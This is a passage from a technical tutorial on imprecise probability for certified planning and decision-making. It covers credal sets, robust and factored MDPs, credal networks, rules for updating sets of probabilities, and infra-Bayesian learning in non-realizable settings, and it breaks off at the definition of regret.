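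When a neural network has learned the dynamics, the main obstacle is bounding where a whole cell can go in one step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes such bounds by enclosing the network's output between linear functions of its input. The method produces sets of reachable states, not probabilities. Gracia and Lahijanian's construction needs only an outer bound on the reachable states for each piece of noise, so it could in principle use these sets. The guarantee would then cover only the network, so the modeller would still have to add a margin for the difference between the network and the physical system.

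### Finding out why a bound is poor

For the three-variable robot with 37 pieces of noise, the interval MDP gave an average lower bound of 0.048 and an average upper bound of 0.976. These bounds are almost uninformative, yet the same controller succeeded in 87% of simulated runs. Such a large gap between the lower bound and the simulations suggests that the problem is in the abstraction rather than the controller. Dividing the noise into 101 pieces raised the average lower bound to 0.479 with the same cells, and the set-valued MDP raised it to 0.707. Cell size was therefore not the main cause of the loose bound, and smaller cells would have required much more computation without fixing most of the problem.

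Refining the grid can also stop helping. For the two-variable robot, the interval MDP's average gap was 0.064 with both 2,026 and 3,601 states. This is probably because a smaller cell is less likely to contain every point where a piece of noise can land, which reduces the lower bounds on individual transition probabilities. The set-valued MDP does not depend on those bounds, and its gap still shrank from 0.033 to 0.027.

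Uncertain parameters limit how precise the model can be, even with a finer grid or a better set. Suppose the drone applies a force of 5 newtons for one second. Ignoring drag, it gains 6.7 metres per second if its mass is 0.75 kg and 4 if its mass is 1.25 kg. The next speed is uncertain by 2.7 metres per second even if the current speed is known exactly. With cells 1 metre per second wide, no box fits inside a single cell, so every lower bound is 0. Smaller cells only spread the same uncertainty over more states. The model also allows a different mass at every step, although the real mass stays fixed.

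To find the main cause of a poor bound, an engineer can change one thing at a time: take ten times as many noise samples, halve the cell size, or temporarily fix every parameter at its best estimate. Fixing the parameters does not give a guarantee, but if the bound rises sharply, the engineer should measure them more precisely, for example by weighing the drone, before buying more memory for smaller cells.

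## Large models built from many parts

A system of 20 components, each either working or failed, has $2^{20}$ joint states, so listing their probabilities one by one would take about a million numbers. If each component depends on at most two others, an engineer can instead use at most 80 numbers by writing a table for each component that gives its failure probability for each combination of states of those two. The tables and the graph of dependencies form a *Bayesian network*, in which the probability of a joint state is the product of the matching table entries.

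A *credal network* has the same graph but puts a credal set in each row of each table. Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, illustrate the need for one with a 1951 US intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When asked for a number, the analysts could only place the probability between 0.2 and 0.8, an interval that a credal network can use directly.

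The description stays small, since 80 numbers become 80 intervals. Computing with it is harder, because choosing one end of each row's interval gives up to $2^{80}$ different Bayesian networks.

### Two meanings of independence

In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow stands for independence. With credal sets, independence can mean more than one thing, for example when two unconnected components each fail with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6.

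Under *strong independence*, the failures are independent in the ordinary sense under every extreme point of the joint set. *Epistemic irrelevance* requires only that learning the state of one component leaves the credal set for the other unchanged. The following joint distribution meets the weaker condition in both directions:

| | Second works | Second fails |
|---|---|---|
| First works | 2/9 | 2/9 |
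| First fails | 2/9 | 3/9 |

The first component fails with probability 0.5 if the second works and 0.6 if the second fails. Both probabilities lie in the interval, so irrelevance allows this distribution even though the failures are correlated, whereas strong independence excludes it.

*Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) uses these numbers to show that the two joint sets differ. The probability that both components are in the same state lies between 0.5 and 0.52 under strong independence, and between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.45 and 0.56) under epistemic irrelevance. With no assumption about how the components are related, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that both fail, however, lies between 0.25 and 0.36 under both strong independence and epistemic irrelevance.

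Strong independence suits components that each have a fixed but unknown failure probability and share no cause of failure. Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker assumption. Its joint credal set always contains the one for strong independence, so its bounds are valid under either assumption. However, they are looser, and De Bock (2017) acknowledges in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* that they may be too conservative to be useful.

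### Which networks remain easy

Even without credal sets, deciding whether a probability in a general Bayesian network exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, or roughly as hard as deciding whether most cases on an exponentially long list pass a test. Under strong independence, the same question for a credal network is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete, as Cozman and Mauá report in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*. A solver has to find the right combination of extreme points, and checking a single combination is already a PP problem.

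Inference can be much easier on simple graphs. A *polytree* has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A *tree* is a polytree in which no variable has more than one parent. A *hidden Markov model* is a tree that describes a chain of hidden states, each with a noisy reading. The table shows what was known after Mauá and colleagues' 2014 work.

| Network and question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
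|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, next state from the readings so far | polynomial | polynomial |
| Tree, no observations | polynomial | polynomial |
| Tree, with observations | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Polytree, two values per variable | polynomial | open |
| Polytree, three values per variable | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard |

As the first row shows, predicting a machine's next state from its sensors is easy and gives the same result under both conditions, which is useful for monitoring. Inferences about earlier steps can differ between the two. In a two-step example from the same paper, the lower probability of an earlier reading is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance.

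The difficulty of computing bounds also depends on where in the network the probabilities are imprecise. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (Cozman, de Campos and colleagues, 2004) considers networks of two-valued variables in which every part that contains loops has exact probabilities, and the parts connect to each other like a polytree. Bounding a probability in such a network is essentially no harder than computing one in a Bayesian network of the same shape. An engineer choosing which probabilities to measure precisely could therefore start with those inside the loops.

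Under strong independence, no polynomial-time method can approximate probability bounds with a guaranteed limit on its error for all polytrees unless P = NP. Such methods exist if the modeller caps both the number of values per variable and the *treewidth*, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree. An approximate bound with a known error limit is enough for a safety claim, because moving the bound outwards by that limit makes it valid.

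### Planning with many components

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) adds actions, which credal networks lack. In one example, an administrator looks after a ring of computers and can repair one at each step. A computer is more likely to fail if a neighbour is down, but given the current state, the computers fail independently of each other. The example is a *factored MDP*, in which the probability of a joint next state is a product with one factor per component. The robust version gives each component an uncertainty set, and nature picks one distribution from each set.

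A mixture of two distributions with independent failures usually has correlated failures, as in the example of good and bad batches. The set of allowed joint distributions is therefore not convex, and minimising over it involves products of unknowns, which a linear programme cannot handle directly.

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case nevertheless occurs at a combination of extreme points, one from each component's set. If every component's distribution but one is held fixed, the expected value is linear in the remaining one, so its worst value occurs at an extreme point. Repeating this for each component in turn gives the result. A solver can therefore find the exact worst case by trying every combination. With ten two-state computers, that means up to 1,024 combinations for each state and action, and the number of extreme points in a component's set can grow exponentially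 with the number of values the component can take.

A method that needs less computation multiplies the endpoints of the intervals. Suppose one machine fails with probability $p$ in [0.2, 0.6] and another with probability $q$ in [0.1, 0.3]. Both then fail with a probability between 0.02 and 0.18, and only the second fails with a probability between 0.04 and 0.24. If these two probabilities can vary separately within their intervals, the second machine can fail with probability $0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42$. This bound is valid but loose, because $q$ cannot exceed 0.3. PRISM's modelling language combines interval components in this way.

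Schnitzer and colleagues tighten it with *McCormick envelopes*, a technique from global optimisation. Because $p \ge 0.2$ and $q \ge 0.1$, the product $(p-0.2)(q-0.1)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

$$pq \;\ge\; 0.1\,p + 0.2\,q - 0.02.$$

The right-hand side contains no product of unknowns. The solver replaces $pq$ with a new variable and requires it to satisfy this inequality and three others like it, which turns the problem into a linear programme. In the example, this brings the second machine's highest failure probability back to 0.3.

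The envelopes matched the exact answer in all seven benchmarks at every margin tested, though they could still be loose in other problems. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with a margin of 0.025 on each probability.

| Benchmark | Exact | Multiplied intervals | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, chance of avoiding a collision | 0.73 (2,536 s) | 0.65 (6 s) | 0.73 (44 s) |
| Two drones, chance of safe delivery | 0.69 (2,126 s) | 0.63 (90 s) | 0.69 (191 s) |
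| Ten computers, total reward | 50.7 (67 s) | 46.7 (34 s) | 50.7 (64 s) |
| Two chains, expected steps to finish | 331 (778 s) | 451 (0.6 s) | 331 (8 s) |

Wider margins increase the difference. With a margin of 0.1, the expected number of steps for the two chains is at most 1,020, but multiplying intervals gives an upper bound of 6,356.

### Learning the parts separately

Factoring helps even more when the probabilities are learned from data. In a ring of 20 computers, each computer's behaviour depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight combinations per computer. Ignoring repairs, there are 160 local distributions to learn, instead of one for each of about a million joint states. Each observed step also supplies a sample for all 20 computers. The union bound then divides the permitted error among far fewer unknowns, and the result is a PAC guarantee of the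 same form as before. Schnitzer and colleagues note that earlier methods for robust factored MDPs fitted approximate value functions, which gave no valid lower bound.

In the experiments, each model was first learned without using its structure, from a million sampled runs at 99.99% confidence. The experiments then measured how many runs the factored methods needed to reach the same guarantee.

| Benchmark | Guarantee | Unfactored | Factored, multiplied intervals | Factored, McCormick |
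|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.50 | 1,000,000 runs, 872 s | 100,000 runs, 130 s | 60,000 runs, 290 s |
| Computers | 35.3 | 1,000,000 runs, 51,634 s | 45,000 runs, 2,521 s | 13,000 runs, 3,108 s |
| Drones | 0.07 | 1,000,000 runs, 123,357 s | 21,000 runs, 24,416 s | 1,300 runs, 2,555 s |

The data savings are large in every row, but McCormick envelopes do not always save time over multiplied intervals. The drones' guarantee of 0.07 is too weak to be useful, so that row mainly shows how slow unfactored learning is.

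The planner still stores a value for each of the million joint states, and the linear programmes grow exponentially with the number of components. The largest benchmark had 262,144 states. The planner also treats the uncertainty sets as rectangular, which allows one computer's failure probabilities to depend on the state of an unrelated computer on the far side of the ring. This can loosen the bound but not tighten it.

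A wrong graph is more dangerous. If the graph leaves out a power supply that two computers share, no choice of distributions from the local sets can reproduce the correlation between the computers' failures, however much data there is on each one.

### When the state is hidden

The models so far assume that the planner can see the state of every component. In a partially observable MDP, it receives only signals, such as an alarm that sometimes fails to sound, and the best action can depend on the whole history of signals. For tasks with no time limit, computing an optimal policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. An ordinary partially observable MDP is a robust one whose uncertainty sets each have a single member, so the robust problem is at least as hard, as Suilen and colleagues point out.

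Even for rectangular sets, when states are hidden it can also matter whether nature fixes the probabilities once or may change them at every step. The agent acts on its memory of past signals, so nature may gain by changing the probabilities as that memory changes. According to Suilen and colleagues, researchers have made different unstated assumptions about this, and so have computed different optimal values for what looks like the same model.

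A safety case needs only a bound for the policy that the system will run, even if a better policy exists. A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a fixed, limited memory. Pairing each state of that memory with each hidden state gives a finite model with no decisions left to make, and robust value iteration can then bound the controller's value. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a finite list of partially observable models with the same actions and signals. Existing verification techniques can efficiently find a controller's worst-case value across such a list. Finding a good controller is harder, and researchers have tried convex optimisation and recurrent neural networks for that.

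### Writing the model as a program

Engineers need a way to write models like these without listing every state. In a *probabilistic programming language*, they write an ordinary program that tosses coins, and the software works out the probability of each result. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) adds a coin whose bias is unknown. Each such coin has a name, which the compiler tracks.

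One example is an interval model of a robot that must go from a starting point, through a middle point, to a goal. Each move succeeds with a probability in [0.6, 0.9], and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The program makes two moves and gives their unknown choices different names, so neither choice constrains the other.

| Nature's choice for the two moves | Reaches goal | Ends in middle | Ends at start |
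|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 for one, 0.6 for the other | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The robot therefore reaches the goal within two moves with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

Naming an unknown choice makes it possible to tell when the same choice appears in several places. Suppose a fair coin sends a program down one of two branches. In one branch, an unknown choice gives a score of 0 or 10, and in the other, 0 or −10. If both branches use the same name, the two choices must match, so the gains and losses cancel and the expected score is exactly 0. With different names, the expected score can be anything from −5 to 5. Without names, under the usual mathematics for sets of distributions, swapping two unrelated lines of a program can change the answer.

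The compiler rejects a repeated name along a single path, because the name could refer to either the same toss or a new toss of the same coin. A modeller can still make one named choice and use its result twice, but this does not represent a fixed, unknown probability. For example, if the two gates have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ lies in [0.1, 0.9], a program that chooses once between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$ gives a probability of exactly 0.09 for passing both gates. The true probability could be as high as 0.25, at $p = 0.5$, so the program would understate the risk if passing both gates meant an accident.

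The software compiles each program into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, and leaves the weights of the unknown choices open. It can compute bounds in three ways. Trying both extremes of every unknown choice is exact but takes $2^k$ passes for $k$ names. A single pass with intervals is fast and valid but can lose the links between choices. In the example with two branches, it returns −5 to 5 even when the names match. Gradient descent adjusts the unknown choices step by step towards a worse result, but it can stop before it reaches the worst one, so its answer is not a guaranteed bound.

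A second robot example shows why results from gradient descent need checking. A robot crossing a road scores 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for staying at the start. At each move it goes forwards with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If it does not go forwards, it goes backwards with a probability of up to 0.2. Liell-Cock and Staton report a worst expected score of 4.5 from gradient descent, but the expected score of the program as printed cannot exceed 3.52 even in the best case. Its worst expected score is −2.5, when the robot goes forwards with probability 0.5 at both moves and never goes backwards. Trying all 16 combinations of the extreme values of the four unknown probabilities would have caught the error.

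## Updating the set on new evidence

A credal set built from expert ranges or test data has to change when the running system receives evidence about its present situation, such as an alarm or a camera image. Bayes' theorem specifies how to update a single distribution, but researchers still disagree about how to update a set, and every rule they have proposed gives odd results in some cases.

### The standard rule

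The *generalized Bayes rule* applies Bayes' theorem to each member of the set separately. After an event $E$, the set $\mathcal{M}$ becomes

$$\mathcal{M}_E = \{\, p(\cdot \mid E) \;:\; p \in \mathcal{M},\; p(E) > 0 \,\}.$$

Suppose the probability that a component has failed is between 0.01 and 0.05, and an alarm sounds for 90% of failed components and 10% of working ones. If the alarm sounds, the probability of failure is between 0.083 and 0.32. If it stays silent, the probability is between 0.0011 and 0.0058.

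This rule preserves the guarantee from the first section. If the true distribution $p^*$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ and $E$ happens, then $p^*(\cdot \mid E)$ is in $\mathcal{M}_E$, so the new bounds hold too. But these bounds can be too wide to be useful, and an agent acting on them can abandon plans it made earlier.

### Dilation

Someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a second coin whose probability of heads, $q$, could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who has seen neither coin learns only that they match. A match has probability $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ for every $q$. Given a match, the fair coin therefore shows heads with probability $0.5q/0.5 = q$. The observer's probability of heads for the fair coin was exactly 0.5 and now ranges over [0, 1]. If the observer instead learns that the coins differ, the probability is $1-q$, which also ranges over [0, 1].

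*Dilation* means that an interval widens whatever is observed. The alarm case is not dilation, because silence narrows the interval. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied the conditions under which dilation occurs.

The philosopher Roger White objects that if every possible observation leads to [0, 1], a rational person should have held [0, 1] from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two updated sets differ even though their intervals are the same. Someone who knew that the second coin almost always lands heads would treat a match as strong evidence that the first coin landed heads, and a mismatch as strong evidence that it landed tails. Learning whether the coins match is irrelevant only if $q$ is exactly 0.5.

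Even with that explanation, the wide interval is no easier to act on. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the fair coin shows heads. Before an agent hears whether the coins match, the ticket's expected profit is 0.1. Afterwards, its lower expectation is −0.4, so a maximin agent refuses the ticket. An agent who foresees this would pay almost 0.1 not to hear whether the coins match. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, that free information is worth having before a decision.

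An untested sensor can have the same effect. Suppose a fault has probability 0.05, and the sensor is right with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, whether or not there is a fault. Either reading then widens the probability of a fault from 0.05 to the interval [0, 1]. If a little testing establishes only that the sensor is right at least half the time, an alarm gives [0.05, 1] and silence gives [0, 0.05], so silence can no longer raise the probability of a fault.

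### Belief inertia and the imprecise Dirichlet model

A *Beta prior* for a coin of unknown bias works like a record of $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails. After $k$ heads in $n$ real tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

After a hundred heads in a row, a prior with $a = 1$ and $b = 1{,}000{,}000$ still puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.0001, and priors with a larger $b$ put it lower. A set that contains every Beta prior covers the whole range between 0 and 1 before the first toss and still covers it after any number of tosses, which is called *belief inertia*.

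Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, considers an urn in which either all the marbles or exactly one tenth of them are green. The prior probability of "all green" ranges over [0, 1]. After four billion draws with replacement, all of them green, the interval is still [0, 1]. Leaving out the endpoints 0 and 1 does not help, because the set still contains priors small enough to outweigh the draws. If every member instead gives "all green" a prior of at least 0.001, four green draws raise its lower probability to 0.91, but nothing in the evidence supports 0.001 over a smaller minimum.

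Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that if the set must contain every prior compatible with the evidence, belief inertia affects almost all beliefs, because people start with hardly any evidence. He argues that avoiding this means accepting that the choice of initial set is partly subjective. This weakens one of the main arguments for using sets, which is that they avoid arbitrary priors.

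Starting with a narrower interval does not always ensure that the set narrows as evidence comes in. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, note that a set running from 0.1 to 0.9 never narrows if its extreme members do not change with evidence. The remedy has to limit how resistant the priors are to new evidence.

The *imprecise Dirichlet model* does this by fixing the total number of imaginary observations, $s$, and letting their division among the outcomes vary freely. An outcome seen $k$ times in $n$ trials then has a probability between

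$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

With 3 successes in 10 trials and $s = 2$, the interval for the probability of success is [0.25, 0.42]. The interval starts at [0, 1], and its width, $s/(n+s)$, shrinks towards zero as data arrive. An outcome that never occurred in the ten trials still has an upper probability of 0.17.

The model assumes that all trials share the same unknown probabilities, so their order doesn't matter. It also assumes a value for $s$, which determines how quickly the interval narrows as data accumulate. With $s = 100$, the same ten trials give the interval [0.03, 0.94].

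The interval also cannot replace the confidence intervals used to learn an interval MDP, because a world model built from it would have no PAC guarantee. It covers the predictions of the priors in the set, and these soon become nearly equal whether or not they are close to the true probability. For 300 successes in 1,000 trials with $s = 2$, it runs from 0.299 to 0.301. If the true probability is 0.3, an interval computed from 1,000 trials contains it only about 5.5% of the time.

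### Plans that reverse

Ellsberg's urn, with black balls in place of the blue marbles, shows how updating can disrupt a plan. Of the 90 balls, 30 are red. Black has an unknown probability $b$ of up to 2/3, and yellow has probability $2/3 - b$. Someone draws a ball, and an agent holds a bet that pays 1 if won.

As in the earlier example, a maximin agent at first prefers "black or yellow", whose lower probability is 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose lower probability is 1/3. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. By the standard rule, red now has probability $\frac{1/3}{1/3+b}$, which is at least 1/3, and black has probability $\frac{b}{1/3+b}$, which can be 0. The agent therefore switches to "red or yellow".

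The original preference relied on black and yellow offsetting each other. Fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so "black or yellow" wins two times in three whatever the mix. The standard rule deletes the yellow draws, which removes the offset and makes the chance of winning depend on how many balls are black.

The reversal can cost money. An agent that holds "red or yellow" would pay 0.1 to exchange it for "black or yellow" before the news. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it would pay another 0.1 to change back, ending with its original ticket and 0.2 poorer. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win and the agent has wasted 0.1. An agent that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first, but it would then give up the guarantee of 2/3 because it could not trust itself to keep to the plan.

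### Rebuilding the set from single steps

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) identify the sets for which this cannot happen. Their axioms require the agent to follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin theory at every stage and to be *dynamically consistent*. This means that if the agent will consider one plan at least as good as another whatever it learns next, it must consider that plan at least as good now. They prove that an agent following the maximin theory is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by the standard rule and its set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if any probabilities it allows for the next piece of news can be combined with any probabilities it allows after each piece of news.

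The urn's set is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". But their product is the probability of red, which is fixed at 1/3, so each value of one goes with a single value of the other. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original includes every combination, so its probabilities of red range from 1/9 to 1.

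With the enlarged set, the lower probability of "black or yellow" before the draw is 0, and the lower probability of "red or yellow" is still 1/3. The agent therefore prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the news. It is consistent only because it has discarded the one fact it knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their repair reverses the natural preference in this example.

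The enlarged set still gives valid bounds, but the guaranteed probability of "black or yellow" has fallen from 2/3 to 0. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

None of this is a drawback when the modeller describes the uncertainty one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider's example is a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in a fixed interval at every step. Interval MDPs have the same structure, so robust value iteration produces plans that the agent has no reason to abandon halfway.

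### Keeping the value of excluded branches

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original set and changes the update. Its beliefs consist of *affine measures*, which add an offset to a scaled probability distribution. An affine measure $(\lambda\mu, c)$, with $\lambda$ and $c$ at least 0, gives a payoff $f$ the value

$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + c,$$

and the agent evaluates $f$ by the lowest value over the set. An ordinary distribution has $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0$.

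In the finite form that Aryal and colleagues use, learning $E$ changes each affine measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; c) \;\longmapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu 1_E,\;\; c + \lambda E_\mu[\,1_{\text{not } E}\; g\,]\big).$$

The factor $1_E$ is 1 where $E$ holds and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes the branches that did not happen from the distribution. The function $g$ gives the payoff the agent would have received on those branches, and the update adds its expected value to the offset. The update then subtracts the same constant from all the offsets and divides the distributions and offsets by another constant, so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. This rescaling does not change how the agent ranks its options.

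In the urn example, both bets pay 1 on yellow, so $g = 1$ there. When the agent learns "not yellow", each distribution keeps 1/3 for red and $b$ for black, and its offset becomes $2/3 - b$. The table shows the two extreme cases.

| Black balls | Kept for red | Kept for black | Offset | "Red or yellow" | "Black or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

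The lowest values are 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its plan. The rescaling changes nothing here because the smallest offset is already 0 and a payoff of 1 already has value 1.

If the set contains a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option. Subtracting it and dividing by the probability of $E$ gives Bayes' theorem. With several distributions, the offsets differ, as the table shows, and affect which distribution is worst. The update before rescaling is linear and creates no new extreme points, so Aryal and colleagues store only the extreme points that can determine a lower value, which keeps the extra storage modest.

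The drawback is that the agent's beliefs now depend on its payoffs. If the tickets paid nothing on yellow, $g$ would be 0, and the agent would prefer red to black on the same evidence. Someone has to specify what every excluded branch would have been worth, which is easy for an urn but much harder for a robot in a city.

The updated value of 2/3 is the guarantee for the whole plan, averaged over draws that include the yellow ones. It does not mean that the ball is black with probability at least 2/3. If the urn has no black balls, the bet is now certain to lose. An operator who wants to know how likely a failure is *now that the alarm has sounded* needs the standard rule, even if the agent uses offsets to choose its actions.

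### Discarding members that predicted poorly

The standard rule treats a member that gave the evidence a probability of one in a billion the same as one that gave it 0.9. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, study maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' theorem to those. In the urn, "not yellow" is most probable if there are no yellow balls, so after one such draw the rule keeps only that possibility and gives black a probability of exactly 2/3. This happens to keep the agent to its plan, but one draw is too little evidence to rule out yellow balls.

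*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) develops a general rule in which people keep the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up the others. The rule includes the standard rule and maximum likelihood as special cases and avoids the problems both have with complete ignorance.

*Alpha Cut* is a simpler compromise. It discards any member that assigned the evidence a probability less than $\alpha$ times the highest assigned by any member, and updates the rest by Bayes' theorem. This removes the stubborn priors that cause belief inertia. It does not prevent dilation in the two-coin example, because every member gave the match a probability of 0.5 and so none is discarded.

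Peden and colleagues compared Alpha Cut, at $\alpha = 0.75$, with other methods in simulated betting. Each player made 1,000 bets on a coin of fixed, unknown bias and saw four new tosses before each bet. A Bayesian player started with a uniform prior. Two other players started with a wide set of Beta priors, each worth 100 imaginary tosses. One updated the set by the standard rule and the other by Alpha Cut. Both ranked bets by giving the best case a weight of 3/4 and the worst case 1/4.

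The two set-based players did about equally well. They won about as much as the Bayesian on moderately biased coins and less on extreme ones. After eight heads in nine tosses, for example, the Bayesian estimated the probability of heads at 0.82 and would bet on heads at a price of 0.7, while both set-based players would bet on tails. A fourth method, Calibration, which takes its intervals from classical confidence intervals, had matched the Bayesian in earlier tests. None of these players used maximin, so the results concern average winnings rather than worst-case guarantees.

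Peden and colleagues also report two failures of Alpha Cut. Starting from complete ignorance, its interval for heads is [0.75, 1] after one head and still [0.75, 1] after 200 heads in a row. After three heads and one tail, the player with the wide set pays 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.6 for a ticket on tails, and is certain to lose 0.2.

Neither failure follows from Alpha Cut as they define it. Their calculations set the lower probability of heads at 0.75 times its upper probability, and do the same separately for tails, whereas the definition compares how probable each member made the recorded tosses. After 200 heads in a row, the definition keeps only members that give the next head a probability of at least 0.9986. It also gives one set for both bets. The lower probabilities of heads and tails in that set add up to at most 1, so a maximin player would never pay 0.6 for each bet.

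Another of their objections does hold. With $\alpha = 0.75$, a single head is enough to discard the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because a fair coin lands heads with a probability of only 0.5.

An update rule that discards members of the set can discard the true one, which is the main danger for a safety guarantee. If the set contains every possible bias of a coin and the coin is tossed many times, Alpha Cut with $\alpha = 0.75$ eliminates the true bias about 45% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.15 reduces this to about 5%, and the surviving biases then form roughly a 95% confidence interval.

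## Learning when no hypothesis fully describes the environment

An update rule can keep the true distribution in the set only if the set already contained it. A modeller can often ensure this for one machine with a few known states, but nobody can write down a distribution that describes every driver, pedestrian and rival robot in a city. A learning problem is *non-realizable* if none of the learner's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, handles such problems with partial hypotheses. Each one specifies some of the environment's behaviour and leaves the rest to nature, the imagined opponent of earlier sections.

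### Why the true environment is missing

A Bayesian's predictions eventually match what happens if the prior gives the true environment positive probability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how this can fail when that probability is zero. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. But the tosses come in blocks that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After seven tosses the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight tosses are tails. After 1,023 tosses it gives tails a probability of about 2/3, and the next 1,024 are heads, so the runs of wrong predictions get longer as the data grow.

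A better prior could include the doubling pattern, but no prior that a computer can use includes every pattern. For example, each bit of a sequence could be the opposite of the one the learner considers more likely. Computing that sequence takes slightly more work than running the learner, so the learner cannot run it as one of its own hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

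Even in a small world, an agent may also lack a hypothesis that fully describes its environment if that environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may itself lie outside it, so if both players use such a strategy, each may face an opponent it never considered. Finding a natural class that contains its own learning strategies is still an open problem, despite some progress.

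One reader of Gelb's essay doubted that a learner must be able to simulate its environment. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a learner can tell them apart with one query by submitting a network in which every point is connected to every other. The first function returns the number of points, and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived. A class that engineers can specify and a learner can search is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for open environments, but realizability is still a reasonable assumption for many narrow tasks.

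### A hypothesis with a gap in it

Kosoy's standard example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including something no computer could predict. The matching credal set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0.

To see how the gap affects decisions, suppose the learner can bet on each bit or pass. A correct bet wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1. Nature sees each bet before it sets an odd bit. Betting on 0 at an even bit always wins 1.10. At an odd bit, either bet has a lower expectation of −1, so the maximin choice is to pass. This strategy guarantees 1.10 for every two bits, or 0.55 per bit.

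Averaging over the credal set would remove this caution, because it would leave the learner with a single distribution over the bits. Under any such distribution, one of the two bets on the next odd bit wins with probability at least 1/2 and has an expected profit of at least 0.05, so the learner bets every time. Nature can make all of those bets lose, which cuts the winnings from 1.10 to 0.10 for every two bits. A Bayesian can avoid this loss by modelling how the bits respond to the bets, as in the coin and die puzzle, but a learner that keeps the whole credal set can avoid it without such a model.

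In the general theory a hypothesis maps each policy to a credal set over everything that might then happen. The version with proved learning guarantees is simpler. In a *bandit* problem, the learner picks one option, or arm, in each round and then starts afresh. A hypothesis $h$ maps each arm $x$ to a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows a class of hypotheses but not which of them, $h^*$, is true. Each round has three steps:

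1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. Nature picks any distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, possibly a different one each time and possibly in response to the whole history.
3. The learner observes an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and collects the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The value of an arm under $h$ is its lower expectation, and the value of the hypothesis is the best guarantee that any arm offers:

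$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad V_h = \max_x v_h(x).$$

### Regret and learnability

The learner's *regret* over $T$ rounds compares its reward with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but cannot foresee nature's choices:

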